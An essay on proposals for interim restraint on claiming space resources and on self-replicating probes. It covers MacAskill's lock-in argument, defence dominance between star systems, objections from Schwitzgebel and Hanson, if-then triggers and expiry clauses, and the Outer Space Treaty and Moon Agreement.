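# Interim restraint on space resource claims and self-replicating probes

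## What could be claimed in space and why an early claim might last

Space resources are the matter, energy and positions beyond Earth that someone could use, from ice at the Moon's poles to other star systems. Apart from the orbits around Earth, nearly all of them are unused. A small number of writers, many of them philosophers who think about the very long run, propose interim restraint, which would bar anyone from taking or using space resources until people decide collectively what to do with them.

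The rule would stop appropriation, which means taking something as one's own to the exclusion of others. A formal claim can do that, but so can occupation or mere use. A company that mines the only ice in a crater has appropriated the ice, even if it says it doesn't own the crater.

Many of the proposals draw on the idea of a long reflection, a period in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, deliberates before making choices it can't reverse. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours warns in *Space governance* that if rival groups rush to settle beyond Earth on their own, humanity-wide agreement to such a pause could become much harder to reach.

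Waiting has drawbacks, so a rule that makes everyone wait should bring some benefit. This rule is meant to prevent a bad first division of space that nobody could later undo. It is easy to show how much could be claimed, but much harder to determine whether the first division would last.

### How much there is

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. About 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach Earth. Dividing one by the other:

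3.8 × 10^26 W ÷ 1.7 × 10^17 W ≈ 2.2 × 10^9

For every watt of sunlight that reaches Earth, roughly two billion go elsewhere, nearly all of them into empty space. A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun that would catch a substantial part of that light. Even an unfinished swarm could be valuable. A group that controlled one ten-millionth of the Sun's output would have more than 200 times the sunlight that falls on the whole Earth. Depending on how fast a swarm could grow, its first builder might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.

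The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the Milky Way, according to the figure used in *A Map of the Universe*, a 2003 paper. The same paper estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. They can't reach every star because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away faster than anything sent from Earth could follow. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) finds that 95% of the galaxies astronomers can now observe are already out of reach. The remaining 20 billion or so contain at least 10^21 stars. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is more than a hundred billion stars each, over half as many as in the Milky Way.

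The limit moves inward every year, but too slowly to be a strong reason to hurry. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the annual loss at about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach. At that rate, a thousand-year pause would lose about one part in five million.

The usual idea is to settle these places with self-replicating probes rather than by sending people. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends them onward. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-copying machines. 80,000 Hours compares it to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that drops more acorns. One wave of launches might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle.

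The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. He gives this estimate in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. An hour of the Sun's total output equals about 255,000 years of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so only an actor that already had a good part of a Dyson swarm could readily supply the energy.

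A very fast craft would be hard to recall. If it leaves at 99% of the speed of light and someone sends a recall order a year later, the order will take another 99 years to reach it. The recall would then work only if the builders had designed the craft to accept later orders.

### From a first claim to a permanent holding

Lock-in is the usual word for an outcome that sticks, and it turns out to be awkward to define. MacAskill borrows his definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who give it in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, here an AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) On their definition, some feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

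- Up to then, there is "notable uncertainty" about the form the feature will eventually take.
- From then on, much less doubt remains, and only a far narrower range of outcomes is still at all likely.

An event can narrow the future even if the world keeps changing afterwards. If the United States or China became the dominant power after someone built superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, MacAskill would count that as such an event, even though either country's government might later change beyond recognition. Finnveden and colleagues give an example closer to the present subject, in which many independent groups send waves of settlers in different directions and nobody can coordinate the whole from then on.

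They also admit a drawback of their definition, which covers both a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess and a thoughtful society that has reflected so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. That difference is central to interim restraint, because its supporters can accept that humanity will one day make a permanent decision about space, but they object to making it before anyone has thought about it.

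MacAskill's argument about star systems goes roughly like this:

1. Star systems are defence-dominant, which is to say that holding one is much easier than conquering one.
2. So whoever first holds a star system can keep it for as long as they want to.
3. Death need not end the holding. AI systems don't age, future medicine may stop people from ageing, and an owner who does die can leave the system to heirs.
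4. Owners may sell or give away what they have. But what they have to sell depends on what they got at the start.
5. So the first distribution strongly shapes every later one, indefinitely.

Step 4 is that trade would not erase the effects of an unequal initial division. Suppose one group starts with 90 star systems and another with 10. Trade can make both better off, and if the large group cares only about nearby stars, the small one might swap its 10 for 30 remote ones. But the small group's bargaining position would still depend on having started with 10.

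If the first division matters this much, the method of dividing matters too, and MacAskill has concerns about each method he considers. Under "finders keepers", the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins end up with essentially everything. An auction favours whoever is richest when it is held. Some principled procedure might do better, but a misguided principle would last just as long as a good one.

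Even if ownership lasted, the owners' goals might change. AI might be able to prevent this. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution run by AI systems that hold a fixed set of goals. It stores copies of the original system in many places, uses error correction so that the copies don't decay, and restarts an untouched copy whenever it needs to check whether later systems have drifted. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable in this way for a trillion years, though they commit themselves only to a probability of at least 20%. They think an encounter with aliens is the most likely cause of disruption. Their claims are about whether such an institution could be built, not whether anyone would want to build it.

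### Whether defenders would really win

Step 1 is the weakest part of the argument. MacAskill states it conditionally, and he points out that defensive advantages on Earth have never lasted. Castles and trenches favoured the defender until somebody invented a way past them.

The most detailed case for defence dominance in space comes from a 2026 video by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, based on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Wiblin describes a war between two civilisations that each control every star in their own galaxy, in which the attacker has three weapons, all using only physics known today.

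Lasers are the most frightening, since they arrive without warning. A galaxy's worth of them might put 10^35 watts on one spot. It takes about 10^32 joules to blow the Earth apart, so the Earth would last around a millisecond. (Wiblin's figure is a few microseconds, which doesn't fit his own numbers.) An attacker in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, sees where a target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit despite this delay, but the attacker couldn't predict the location of a habitat that changes course at random.

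Projectiles travelling at 90% of the speed of light can steer as they approach, which solves the aiming problem. But light from the launch arrives before they do, so a defender who spots it has more than a quarter of a million years to prepare. The defender needs only to push each projectile slightly off course, which takes far less energy than the attacker used to accelerate it.

Invasion fleets would do worst because they have to brake. Braking from such speeds would make them visible to the defenders for thousands of years, ruining any surprise, and they would arrive with supply lines millions of light years long. Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender would survive, that an attacker would lose more than it could gain, and that whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it.

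The argument is reasonable for galaxies, given its assumptions, but MacAskill needs it to hold for star systems, where it is a good deal weaker. Nearly all of the defender's advantage comes from distance. An attacker at the nearest star, about 4.2 light years away, would aim using information less than nine years out of date when the beam lands, compared with five million years for an attacker in Andromeda. The warning time for a projectile at 90% of light speed drops to under six months. Defenders would still have their industry nearby, but offence and defence look much more evenly matched.

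Defence seems harder still within a single solar system. Wiblin's defender survives by spreading out and moving unpredictably, and he says a civilisation is most vulnerable when it is clustered around one star. A Dyson swarm would be clustered in this way. Early settlements would be even more delicate. According to an article in Nautilus, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell considers space habitats extremely fragile, because a large enough hole in one dome could kill thousands. Cockell sees some hope in this, because settlements that can all destroy each other may deter each other, as nuclear powers have. Such deterrence would also preserve a first division of territory, as long as nobody miscalculated.

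Early claims may still matter even if attackers have the edge. If power stays roughly balanced, territory might change hands repeatedly, and the first division would matter little. But if one actor has a decisive strategic advantage, it can take what the others hold and prevent anyone from taking it back. MacAskill treats such a concentration of power as a separate way that control could become permanent. So if step 1 fails, that would change who ends up with the stars, but their ownership might or might not remain open to change.

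### The objection that it all washes out

More generally, an early claim might not last. Many people have tried to fix the course of the future and failed, and the effects of anything done today might disappear over millions of years.

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that an action today can improve the world a billion years from now only if an unbroken chain of causes connects the two. If the chain has a 50% chance of surviving each century, its chance of surviving all ten million centuries is less than one in 10^1,000,000. He then tries assumptions much more favorable to longtermism: a 1% chance that humanity locks in good values and nearly eliminates the risk of extinction within 10,000 years, and after that only a 1% chance per million years that something breaks the chain. Even then, the chain has about a 0.004% chance of lasting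 the remaining billion years, which must be multiplied by the initial 1%.

MacAskill replies that past instability is poor evidence of future instability. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it still ends up in a slot. He thinks societies kept changing because rulers died, rulers couldn't choose their successors' values, new inventions upset the old order, and outsiders invaded. Advanced technology could remove each of these causes. He adds that a government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure itself for 20 more, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

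The two sides' underlying disagreement is about how likely an arrangement is to break down each century and whether that chance stays constant. If it stays at 10%, an arrangement has about a one-in-three chance of lasting a thousand years and about a one-in-38,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. If it starts at 10% and halves every century, the arrangement has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Schwitzgebel gets tiny probabilities because the risk in his calculations neither falls to zero nor keeps falling. MacAskill's argument requires the risk to keep falling. He describes mechanisms that could make this happen, but they are far from evidence that it will.

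MacAskill also replies to people who accept the wash-out objection but make an exception for human extinction. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If all life on Earth died, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who occupies the region, which is the same sort of effect that a first division of the stars would have. This argument works against people who make the exception, but not against Schwitzgebel, who thinks we are just as clueless about the billion-year effects of extinction.

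A reader's comment on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of MacAskill's essay, raises the separate possibility that several undying institutions with conflicting values might keep fighting. Natural selection would then continue among them. If defence were dominant, these rivals couldn't conquer each other and selection would have little effect, but defence dominance is the premise in doubt.

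MacAskill and others who make this argument are fairly open about its uncertainty. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as a weak point of his case in *Weak point in “most important century”* and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. That estimate covers AI-run institutions and immortal rulers as well as star systems.

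A weaker claim is enough to justify interim restraint, however. Schwitzgebel's argument concerns effects a billion years away, and he accepts that people can sensibly make humble guesses about the next thousand years. A division of the solar system would be worth getting right even if it lasted only a thousand years.

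## Proposals to postpone claims until the world has deliberated

MacAskill proposes postponing the division of space to avoid the danger of a bad first division. He and his colleague Fin Moorhouse made the basic case in Forethought's March 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress in which AI systems do most of the research on AI. They compare space with the land that Russia took. Partly because it had better weapons, Russia expanded its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and it still owes much of its power to that land. A country with a temporary lead in technology could do the same in space on a far larger scale, without attacking anyone or making any other country poorer.

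Rivals might therefore find it hard to know when to object. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a clear law would help, because other countries would be more likely to step in against a plainly illegal grab while they still could.

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, August 2025), MacAskill listed what such a law might contain. He hasn't examined the options deeply, and he expects many of the essay's ideas to turn out misguided or even harmful.

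### What a rule could cover

MacAskill names three things a rule could limit: the number of objects people send into orbit, the use of resources elsewhere in the solar system, and the use of resources outside it. The stakes differ a lot. Satellites wear out, so whoever fills an orbit has to keep replacing them. Resources inside the solar system could let one country outgrow all the others. Nearly all resources are outside the solar system, and whoever claims them first might be able to keep them forever.

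He also lists several means, which run roughly from strict to loose:

- a ban on owning or using certain kinds or amounts of space resources
- a requirement to get approval from many countries before claiming or using them
- non-binding agreements between pairs of countries, for which his model is the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring the Moon and beyond
- a widespread norm, with no formal agreement behind it

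A treaty could create stricter rules, but the leading countries could also set precedents through their own decisions. The United States matters most, and it is currently very permissive about private companies extracting space resources.

One of MacAskill's suggestions is a clause that negotiators could add to almost any new space law or treaty. It would bar anyone from travelling beyond the solar system, or claiming to own anything there, without international agreement. Another version would allow such trips only if they were verified to be for science and not for acquiring resources. MacAskill thinks a negotiator might get this through without much pushback. That seems right, since the few spacecraft now leaving the solar system, such as the two Voyagers, are all scientific, and the clause would stop nothing anyone currently does.

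However, the scientific version would be hard to police. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume one-kilogram probes when they estimate the energy needed to settle other galaxies. A probe that small could be launched with a telescope. Inspectors would have to find it before launch, because nobody could count on recalling it afterwards.

Early rules about small activities also matter because they could later apply to much larger ones. Letting a company keep whatever it digs up seems harmless when companies dig up only a few tonnes of lunar ice. If a company had robots that could build more robots, the same rule would let it take whole asteroids. MacAskill therefore wants norms for small uses that would still be acceptable at an enormous scale. He thinks it is unclear which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main treaty on space, so the treaty is of limited help.

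He thinks governments will probably allow the widespread acquisition of space resources rather than wait, and that "seizers keepers" is a reasonably likely result.

### Rules that start later

MacAskill suggests if-then triggers, under which a rule takes effect only once a stated, observable condition holds, rather than on the day countries sign it. His two examples are the start of an intelligence explosion and the growth of the space economy to 1% of the size of Earth's.

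A rule is easier to accept if it takes effect only once a trigger is met. MacAskill presumes that those who would have to agree think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years, so they would be giving up something they don't expect to have. Companies could still mine the Moon on a small scale.

The 1% threshold sounds early, but how much warning it gives depends on the doubling time, the time a growing industry takes to double in size. If Earth's economy stays the same size, the space economy has to grow a hundredfold to get from 1% of it to 100%:

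log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings

With a doubling time of two years, that takes about 13 years. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think automated industry might double its output every few years or every few months, and that peak rates could be faster still. With a doubling time of two months, it would take about 13 months, which would leave diplomats so little time to negotiate after the trigger that they would need to agree on the terms beforehand.

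They would also need to define the space economy carefully. Industry estimates put it at around $600 billion in 2024, already about half of 1% of world output. Nearly all of that is satellite services, ground equipment and government spending, so the trigger could go off because more people bought satellite internet. A better trigger would count only what people make from matter and energy beyond Earth's orbit.

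The start of an intelligence explosion is harder to observe. The companies and governments the rule is meant to bind would have the best evidence, and they would have a reason to deny that an explosion had started.

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, proposed a trigger that would convene a meeting rather than impose a ban. Countries that verifiably paused their AI development could send delegates to draft treaties, including on newly usable resources in space. The right to take part would reward countries for pausing. A drawback is that delegates would have to start writing property law for the solar system in the brief period before one country's lead became irreversible.

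### Rules that expire

MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people reauthorise them, perhaps every 20 years. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Jefferson's principle is at least as strong an objection to permanent ownership of a star system as it is to a permanent ban on claiming one.

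If AI sped up progress so much that a century's worth took place every decade, a 20-year rule would span two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill's alternative is to measure the period in computation, so that a law would end once computers had done a set amount of work. This ties the deadline more closely to how much thinking could have happened, but it also lets whoever owns the most computers bring the deadline forward.

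His example of a successful temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries set it up in 1964 under interim agreements. They began negotiating definitive agreements in 1969, and these came into force in 1973. MacAskill says that the temporary status of the first agreements helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. Comsat, the American member, began with about 61% of the shares, and other governments could accept that more easily if they knew they would get to renegotiate. The definitive agreements created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

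A pause on space claims would lack much of what helped Intelsat. Countries had reason to join Intelsat because it was building something useful and only members had a share in running it, whereas a country that stayed out of a pause could claim space resources while the others held back. Time also helped Intelsat's weaker members, because Europe and Japan were developing their own space industries and so gained bargaining power. If one country is pulling ahead in AI, its rivals' bargaining position would worsen with each year of a pause.

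Intelsat's interim agreements stayed in force during the four years of negotiation. A pause with a reauthorisation clause, by contrast, would lapse if nobody renewed it, even if talks were still under way, and the race to claim space resources would begin.

Whether the pause continues or lapses by default can matter more than anything else in the text. Suppose that 20 powers vote independently and each has a 90% chance of supporting a proposal. All 20 will support it only about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), so a proposal that requires unanimity will fail about 88% of the time. The pause then continues if the proposal was to end it, but lapses if the proposal was to renew it.

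### A treaty of 1700

None of this explains why a pause would be legitimate if one country wants to buy a large part of the galaxy and the others want to sell. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a post by an AI alignment researcher on the forum LessWrong, gives an answer. It proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the narrow job of keeping the peace between countries, and one of its duties would be to stop premature claims to space.

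The author imagines a treaty, signed in 1700, that gives England the whole Milky Way apart from Earth and gives the other major powers Canada, and thinks people today should regard it as illegitimate. By the same reasoning, it would be illegitimate for Singapore to trade money or natural resources now for a large part of the reachable universe, and the AI should stop any probes Singapore sent to settle it.

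One reason the author gives is that the powers of 1700 don't represent people alive now or future generations. They hardly represented people alive then, either, since the Indigenous nations living across Canada would have had no say in the deal.

Today's governments don't speak for future people, but as stated, this objection applies too broadly. It would rule out a treaty dividing space in 2530 as well as one in 2030, and it would also rule out a treaty that imposed a pause. If lack of standing is enough to void an agreement, perhaps nobody will ever be entitled to use space or to forbid its use.

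A supporter of the pause can reply that it takes less from future people than dividing space resources would, because they can end the pause. I think this is right if they really can end it, but an agreement's standing then becomes a matter of degree. It has more standing if it includes more of the people it affects and leaves more options open for those it can't include.

The author's other reason is that nobody gave informed consent. The powers of 1700 couldn't have known how many stars in the Milky Way they were giving up, let alone that anyone might reach them. Ignorance alone doesn't make a deal unfair, though. People buy fire insurance because they don't know whether their house will burn down. But they know what a fire is and roughly what the house is worth, while the signatories of 1700 would have had no comparable grasp of a galaxy. Governments today are in between, because they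 can estimate the number of stars but don't know how soon anyone could use them, or for what.

Lack of information can end, unlike lack of standing. As people learn what space resources are good for, their consent becomes better informed and the case for waiting gets weaker. The night-watchman post acknowledges that it has no worked-out scheme for opening parts of space to claims over time.

One commenter thinks the precaution is unnecessary because the world would ignore a claim like England's. In the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands outside Europe between themselves. They often renegotiated it, and almost everyone else ignored it. This is a good point about claims on paper, but it is much less reassuring about a star system that already contains the claimant's machines, especially if star systems are easy to defend. Even Tordesillas had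 lasting effects where settlers came after it, as in Brazil, where people still speak Portuguese.

### Hanson's objection and the pause that never ends

The economist Robin Hanson (2021) attacked the whole idea of a long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. Ord had suggested a duration of centuries or more, and MacAskill perhaps a million years.

Hanson's argument, excerpted at length in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, starts from the fact that irreversible change is common. Many people's small choices in the same direction add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would take a world government. People would also get used to a static world and come to see it as proper. If ending the pause required a strong consensus,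 a small group could keep it going, perhaps forever.

He does allow that people might be able to slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times". A time-limited pause on space claims fits that description well, since people could go on changing nearly everything about life on Earth.

A pause on space claims would still leave a lot of room for people to keep getting richer on Earth. This matters because *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity produces energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and that it could produce 100 times as much by capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts. At 3% growth a year, a hundredfold increase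 would take about 156 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take less than seven, and a pause would begin to constrain growth much sooner.

Hanson's worry about world government still partly applies. Even a narrow pause has to bind everyone, because a single launch could defeat it.

In the discussion of Hanson's post, one commenter suggests allowing changes that are very hard to reverse and forbidding only those irreversible in principle. Another answers that, given unlimited resources, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. A fast probe built to ignore recall orders is a good counterexample.

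The objection that the pause might never end is harder to answer. A commenter defending the long reflection notes that human societies were extremely static for most of history, so people seem well adapted to living that way. That makes a long pause look more feasible, but it also makes people less likely ever to end it. Some readers of the night-watchman post fear that its AI would be a form of lock-in, or come close to global authoritarianism. The author wants a procedure for amending the AI's duties or retiring it, but thinks this should require a consensus of the major powers, which would be hard to reach, as the example of the 20 powers shows.

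An expiry date would prevent a permanent pause, but everyone would know when space would open and could spend the pause preparing to rush in. People might also be no wiser by then. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that time to think isn't enough, because humans lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. Fixing these flaws would take a long process that might fail, so no date chosen in advance can guarantee that people will be ready.

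### Agreements that waiting would prevent

A rush at the end of the pause would be less likely if everyone knew what would happen if the talks failed. However, a commenter on the night-watchman post points out that while countries on Earth can keep what they already own if they fail to agree, space has no such starting point. Somebody has to choose one, and a power that expects to do better without the agreement will object. The negotiators might therefore have to settle some of the hardest questions at the beginning, even though the pause was meant to postpone them.

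There is a separate argument for settling some of them early. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse argues that certain fair deals are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose also that both care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Then each side values the gamble as much as a guaranteed

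10,000^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 100 units

An equal split would guarantee each of them 5,000, which is fifty times better.

If they wait and the American chance of winning rises to 95%, the gamble becomes worth 10,000^0.95, or about 6,300 units, to the United States, which will then refuse an equal split. Moorhouse calculates that both sides prefer an equal split to the race only while the American chance is between about 8% and 92%. A side that is certain to win has no selfish reason to share.

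The argument depends heavily on the assumption about orders of magnitude, because a government that valued every extra unit equally would see almost no difference between the gamble and the equal split, even at the start. Either side might also break the deal once it was strong enough, which Moorhouse treats as a serious problem.

Still, the argument shows that delay in agreeing on shares has a drawback separate from lost starlight. This drawback doesn't apply to delay in using the resources, so countries could agree early on a fallback division, leave the resources alone, and spend the pause looking for a better arrangement.

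However, an early split between the United States and China would look rather like the treaty of 1700. Two governments would be dividing nearly everything, and about six and a half billion living people would be citizens of neither country. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* recommends safeguards for early deals: a requirement that the parties demonstrate they understand the terms, a cap on the share of future resources they can stake, and a way to void deals that were clearly misconceived. These safeguards would help considerably with informed consent, but they wouldn't give the two governments any more standing to act for everyone else.

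### Whether advanced AI makes early rules pointless

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, summarised MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper and agreed that, ideally, nobody should grab space resources until there is a plan. In the comments, Yarrow Bouchard objected that work on space governance can wait and be left to AGI. If AGI arrives in ten years and then produces a century of progress every decade, ten years of this work would take one year, so people who waited for AGI would finish in year 11 instead of year 10. Bouchard argued that if people couldn't trust AGI with the job, that would be a problem of AI safety or capability, which they should work on now.

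Jordan Stone replied that this considers only the extremes, in which AI either goes catastrophically wrong or solves everything. Several rival groups might control powerful AI systems. AI might be very good at building in space but poor at governing, or leaders might ignore its advice. Stone also thinks some advantages would already be in place when AGI arrived, such as access to asteroids and the lunar poles, launch capacity, and military systems in space. These would matter more if AGI came in 2060 than in 2030, because space industry would have had longer to grow.

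Bouchard answered that if AGI will freeze existing advantages in space, it will presumably freeze dictatorships, class disparities and military power as well. Bouchard argued that nobody can fix all of those in ten years, so people should worry about AGI itself.

Bouchard is right that space isn't unique in this respect, which is a fair challenge to anyone who would make it a top priority. The arithmetic is less convincing because it treats space governance as research, which AI could speed up, but an agreement also needs the consent of rivals. In Moorhouse's example, the United States would sign an equal split at even odds but refuse one at 95%. If that shift happened during the extra year, better drafting would not bring the deal back. MacAskill expects perhaps only a few years between people realising that widespread space settlement is coming and the settlement itself.

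Early drafts of agreements might help even if nobody signs them soon. *Carving up the future* argues that leaders will probably write the most important agreements under great time pressure, and that ideas already in circulation can shape the language they use. One of its examples is the first Geneva Convention. It began with Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw the aftermath of a battle in 1859, and governments adopted it five years later. But Dunant asked armies to protect the wounded, including their own, so every government got something in return. A country that expected to win the race for space would also want something in return for waiting.

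## The treaty ban on appropriation and the disputed moratorium in the Moon Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union, which led the first race to space, accepted a limit on what they could take. Both proposed drafts of the Outer Space Treaty in 1966, when neither could be sure of landing people on the Moon first, so a ban on claiming the Moon protected whichever came second. This fits Moorhouse's argument for settling terms while the outcome is still open. More than 110 countries have joined the treaty, including every country that can launch people into orbit.

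The Outer Space Treaty is the closest thing in force to interim restraint. Its ban on appropriation has no expiry date and covers everything beyond Earth, including other star systems. But the negotiators never defined appropriation, and governments still disagree about whether mining counts.

### What the treaty forbids

Three articles matter most here:

- Article I makes space free for every country to explore and use, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Countries must do this for the benefit of all countries, however poor.
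- Article II bans national appropriation, whether by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".
- Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. The country must authorise them and keep supervising them.

The treaty allows everyone to use space but not to appropriate it "by means of use". A telescope on the Moon raises little difficulty, because the ground remains after the telescope is removed. A mine raises more, because it uses up the resource it extracts.

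In October 1966, during the treaty negotiations, the French delegate asked whether "use" meant only activities like launching satellites or also exploitation, such as extracting minerals from the Moon. The Soviet delegate replied that no human activity there could justify national appropriation. He added that it would be unwise to write rules for situations nobody could yet judge, and the negotiators left the question for later.

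### Material that has left the ground

American governments have long held that the ban covers natural resources only while they are "in place". Cyrus Vance, then secretary of state, explained this to a Senate committee in 1979. On this reading, a company that digs ice out of a crater can own and sell the ice. Jim Bridenstine, who ran NASA from 2018 to 2021, compared mining to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the fish in the water but a crew owns its catch.

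The best argument for this reading is that the freedom to use space in Article I would be worth little if users had no right to what they produced. Long missions will probably need to turn local ice into drinking water and rocket fuel, which would break the treaty if all extraction were appropriation. The United States, the Soviet Union and China have all brought back Moon rock, and other governments did not accuse them of taking it illegally.

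Opponents start with the words "by means of use". They argue that if the drafters had wanted to ban only territorial claims, they could have stopped after "sovereignty". Mining, they say, can exclude others at least as effectively as a territorial claim can. They also doubt that one company's profits benefit all countries. Indonesia argued in 2021, before the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), that the ban on appropriation applies to space resources. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Russia's space agency, called attempts to privatise the Moon illegal.

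The fishing comparison supports both sides. It shows that people can own things taken from a place nobody owns. But unregulated fishing destroyed many stocks, and governments now limit catches on much of the high seas by treaty. Fish also breed, whereas lunar ice burned as rocket fuel is gone for any practical purpose.

Lawyers normally approach such disputes by looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose, then at what the parties later agreed or did, and they check the result against the record of the negotiations. This helps little here. "National appropriation" has no ordinary meaning, because hardly anyone uses the phrase outside this treaty. The treaty's purpose, peace and cooperation, fits either reading, and delegates postponed the question during the negotiations. The most defensible conclusion is that the treaty neither permits nor forbids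 owning extracted material, so the American position is tenable but far from established.

### Private companies and the case for secure property

Another argument relies on the word "national" in Article II. If the article restrains only countries, a private person might be able to own an asteroid. Gregory Nemitz, an American, registered a claim to the asteroid Eros in 2000, and when a NASA probe landed there the next year, he sent the agency a $20 parking bill. NASA refused to pay, and American courts dismissed his lawsuit.

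The supposed loophole for private claims is weak for land. Under Article VI, a company's activities count as national activities, for which its government is responsible. A title is also of little use unless a government will enforce it, and a government that kept others out of a company's crater would itself be excluding them. In August 1966 a Belgian delegate noted that several delegations took the ban to cover private titles as well as sovereignty, and apparently no one disputed this.

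None of this settles who owns ice once it has been extracted. A court can protect a tank of ice from theft without controlling the crater the ice came from, so the case for private property is much stronger for extracted material than for territory.

The case is also economic. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, warns that companies may miss out on investment without a stable legal basis for owning resources. Space Renaissance International, which campaigns for space settlement, similarly argues in its *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) that public budgets can't pay for a lasting human presence beyond Earth and that private investors need certainty before they commit money.

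Suppose a lunar mine costs $5 billion to build and will earn $8 billion if its owner can keep and sell the ice, but nothing if the title fails. Ignoring interest, the mine breaks even only if the chance that the title holds is at least

5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%

A mine that would otherwise make a 60% profit is therefore a bad investment if its owner thinks there is an even chance that the law will go against it. If the mine isn't built, other people would lose out too, since fuel made on the Moon doesn't have to be lifted from Earth and could make later missions cheaper, including scientific ones.

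This is a good argument for a clear rule, but a weaker one for letting each government write its own, because China has no obligation to respect a title granted by the United States. An international licence could be more secure, even if it limited how much a company took and for how long. Time limits need not deter investment, since oil companies on Earth invest heavily under leases that expire.

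Interim restraint would still have drawbacks for investors. A cap would matter little to a company that wanted a few thousand tonnes of ice, but a lot to one whose investors were betting on claims to whole asteroids. And if governments promised only to decide the permanent rules later, companies would face the kind of uncertainty they complain about.

### The Moon Agreement's trigger

Aldo Armando Cocca, an Argentine delegate to COPUOS, argued that the Outer Space Treaty was deficient because it didn't specifically regulate the use of the Moon's natural resources. His proposal led to the Moon Agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in 1979. The Agreement covers the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system apart from Earth, but not bodies around other stars.

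Article 11 contains the main provisions:

1. The Moon and its natural resources are the common heritage of mankind, a legal status under which no one may own a resource and it is managed for everyone's benefit.
2. No country, company or person may own the surface, what lies beneath it, or "natural resources in place".
3. The parties promise to set up an international regime to govern exploitation "as such exploitation is about to become feasible".
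4. That regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that contributed to exploring the Moon.

The third provision is an if-then trigger, written 46 years before MacAskill recommended such triggers. Its condition is vague, and no official is responsible for announcing that it has been met. A third of the parties can request a conference, which goes ahead if a majority agrees.

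Lawyers disagree about what parties may do before the regime exists. Some read a moratorium into the text, for three reasons. If the Moon's resources belong to everyone, one co-owner can't sell them before the others agree on terms. The promise to set up the regime when exploitation is about to become feasible would also have little purpose if companies could take the best deposits during negotiations. And Article 6 lets parties use lunar minerals in suitable quantities to support scientific missions, which would be unnecessary to specify if they could already mine freely.

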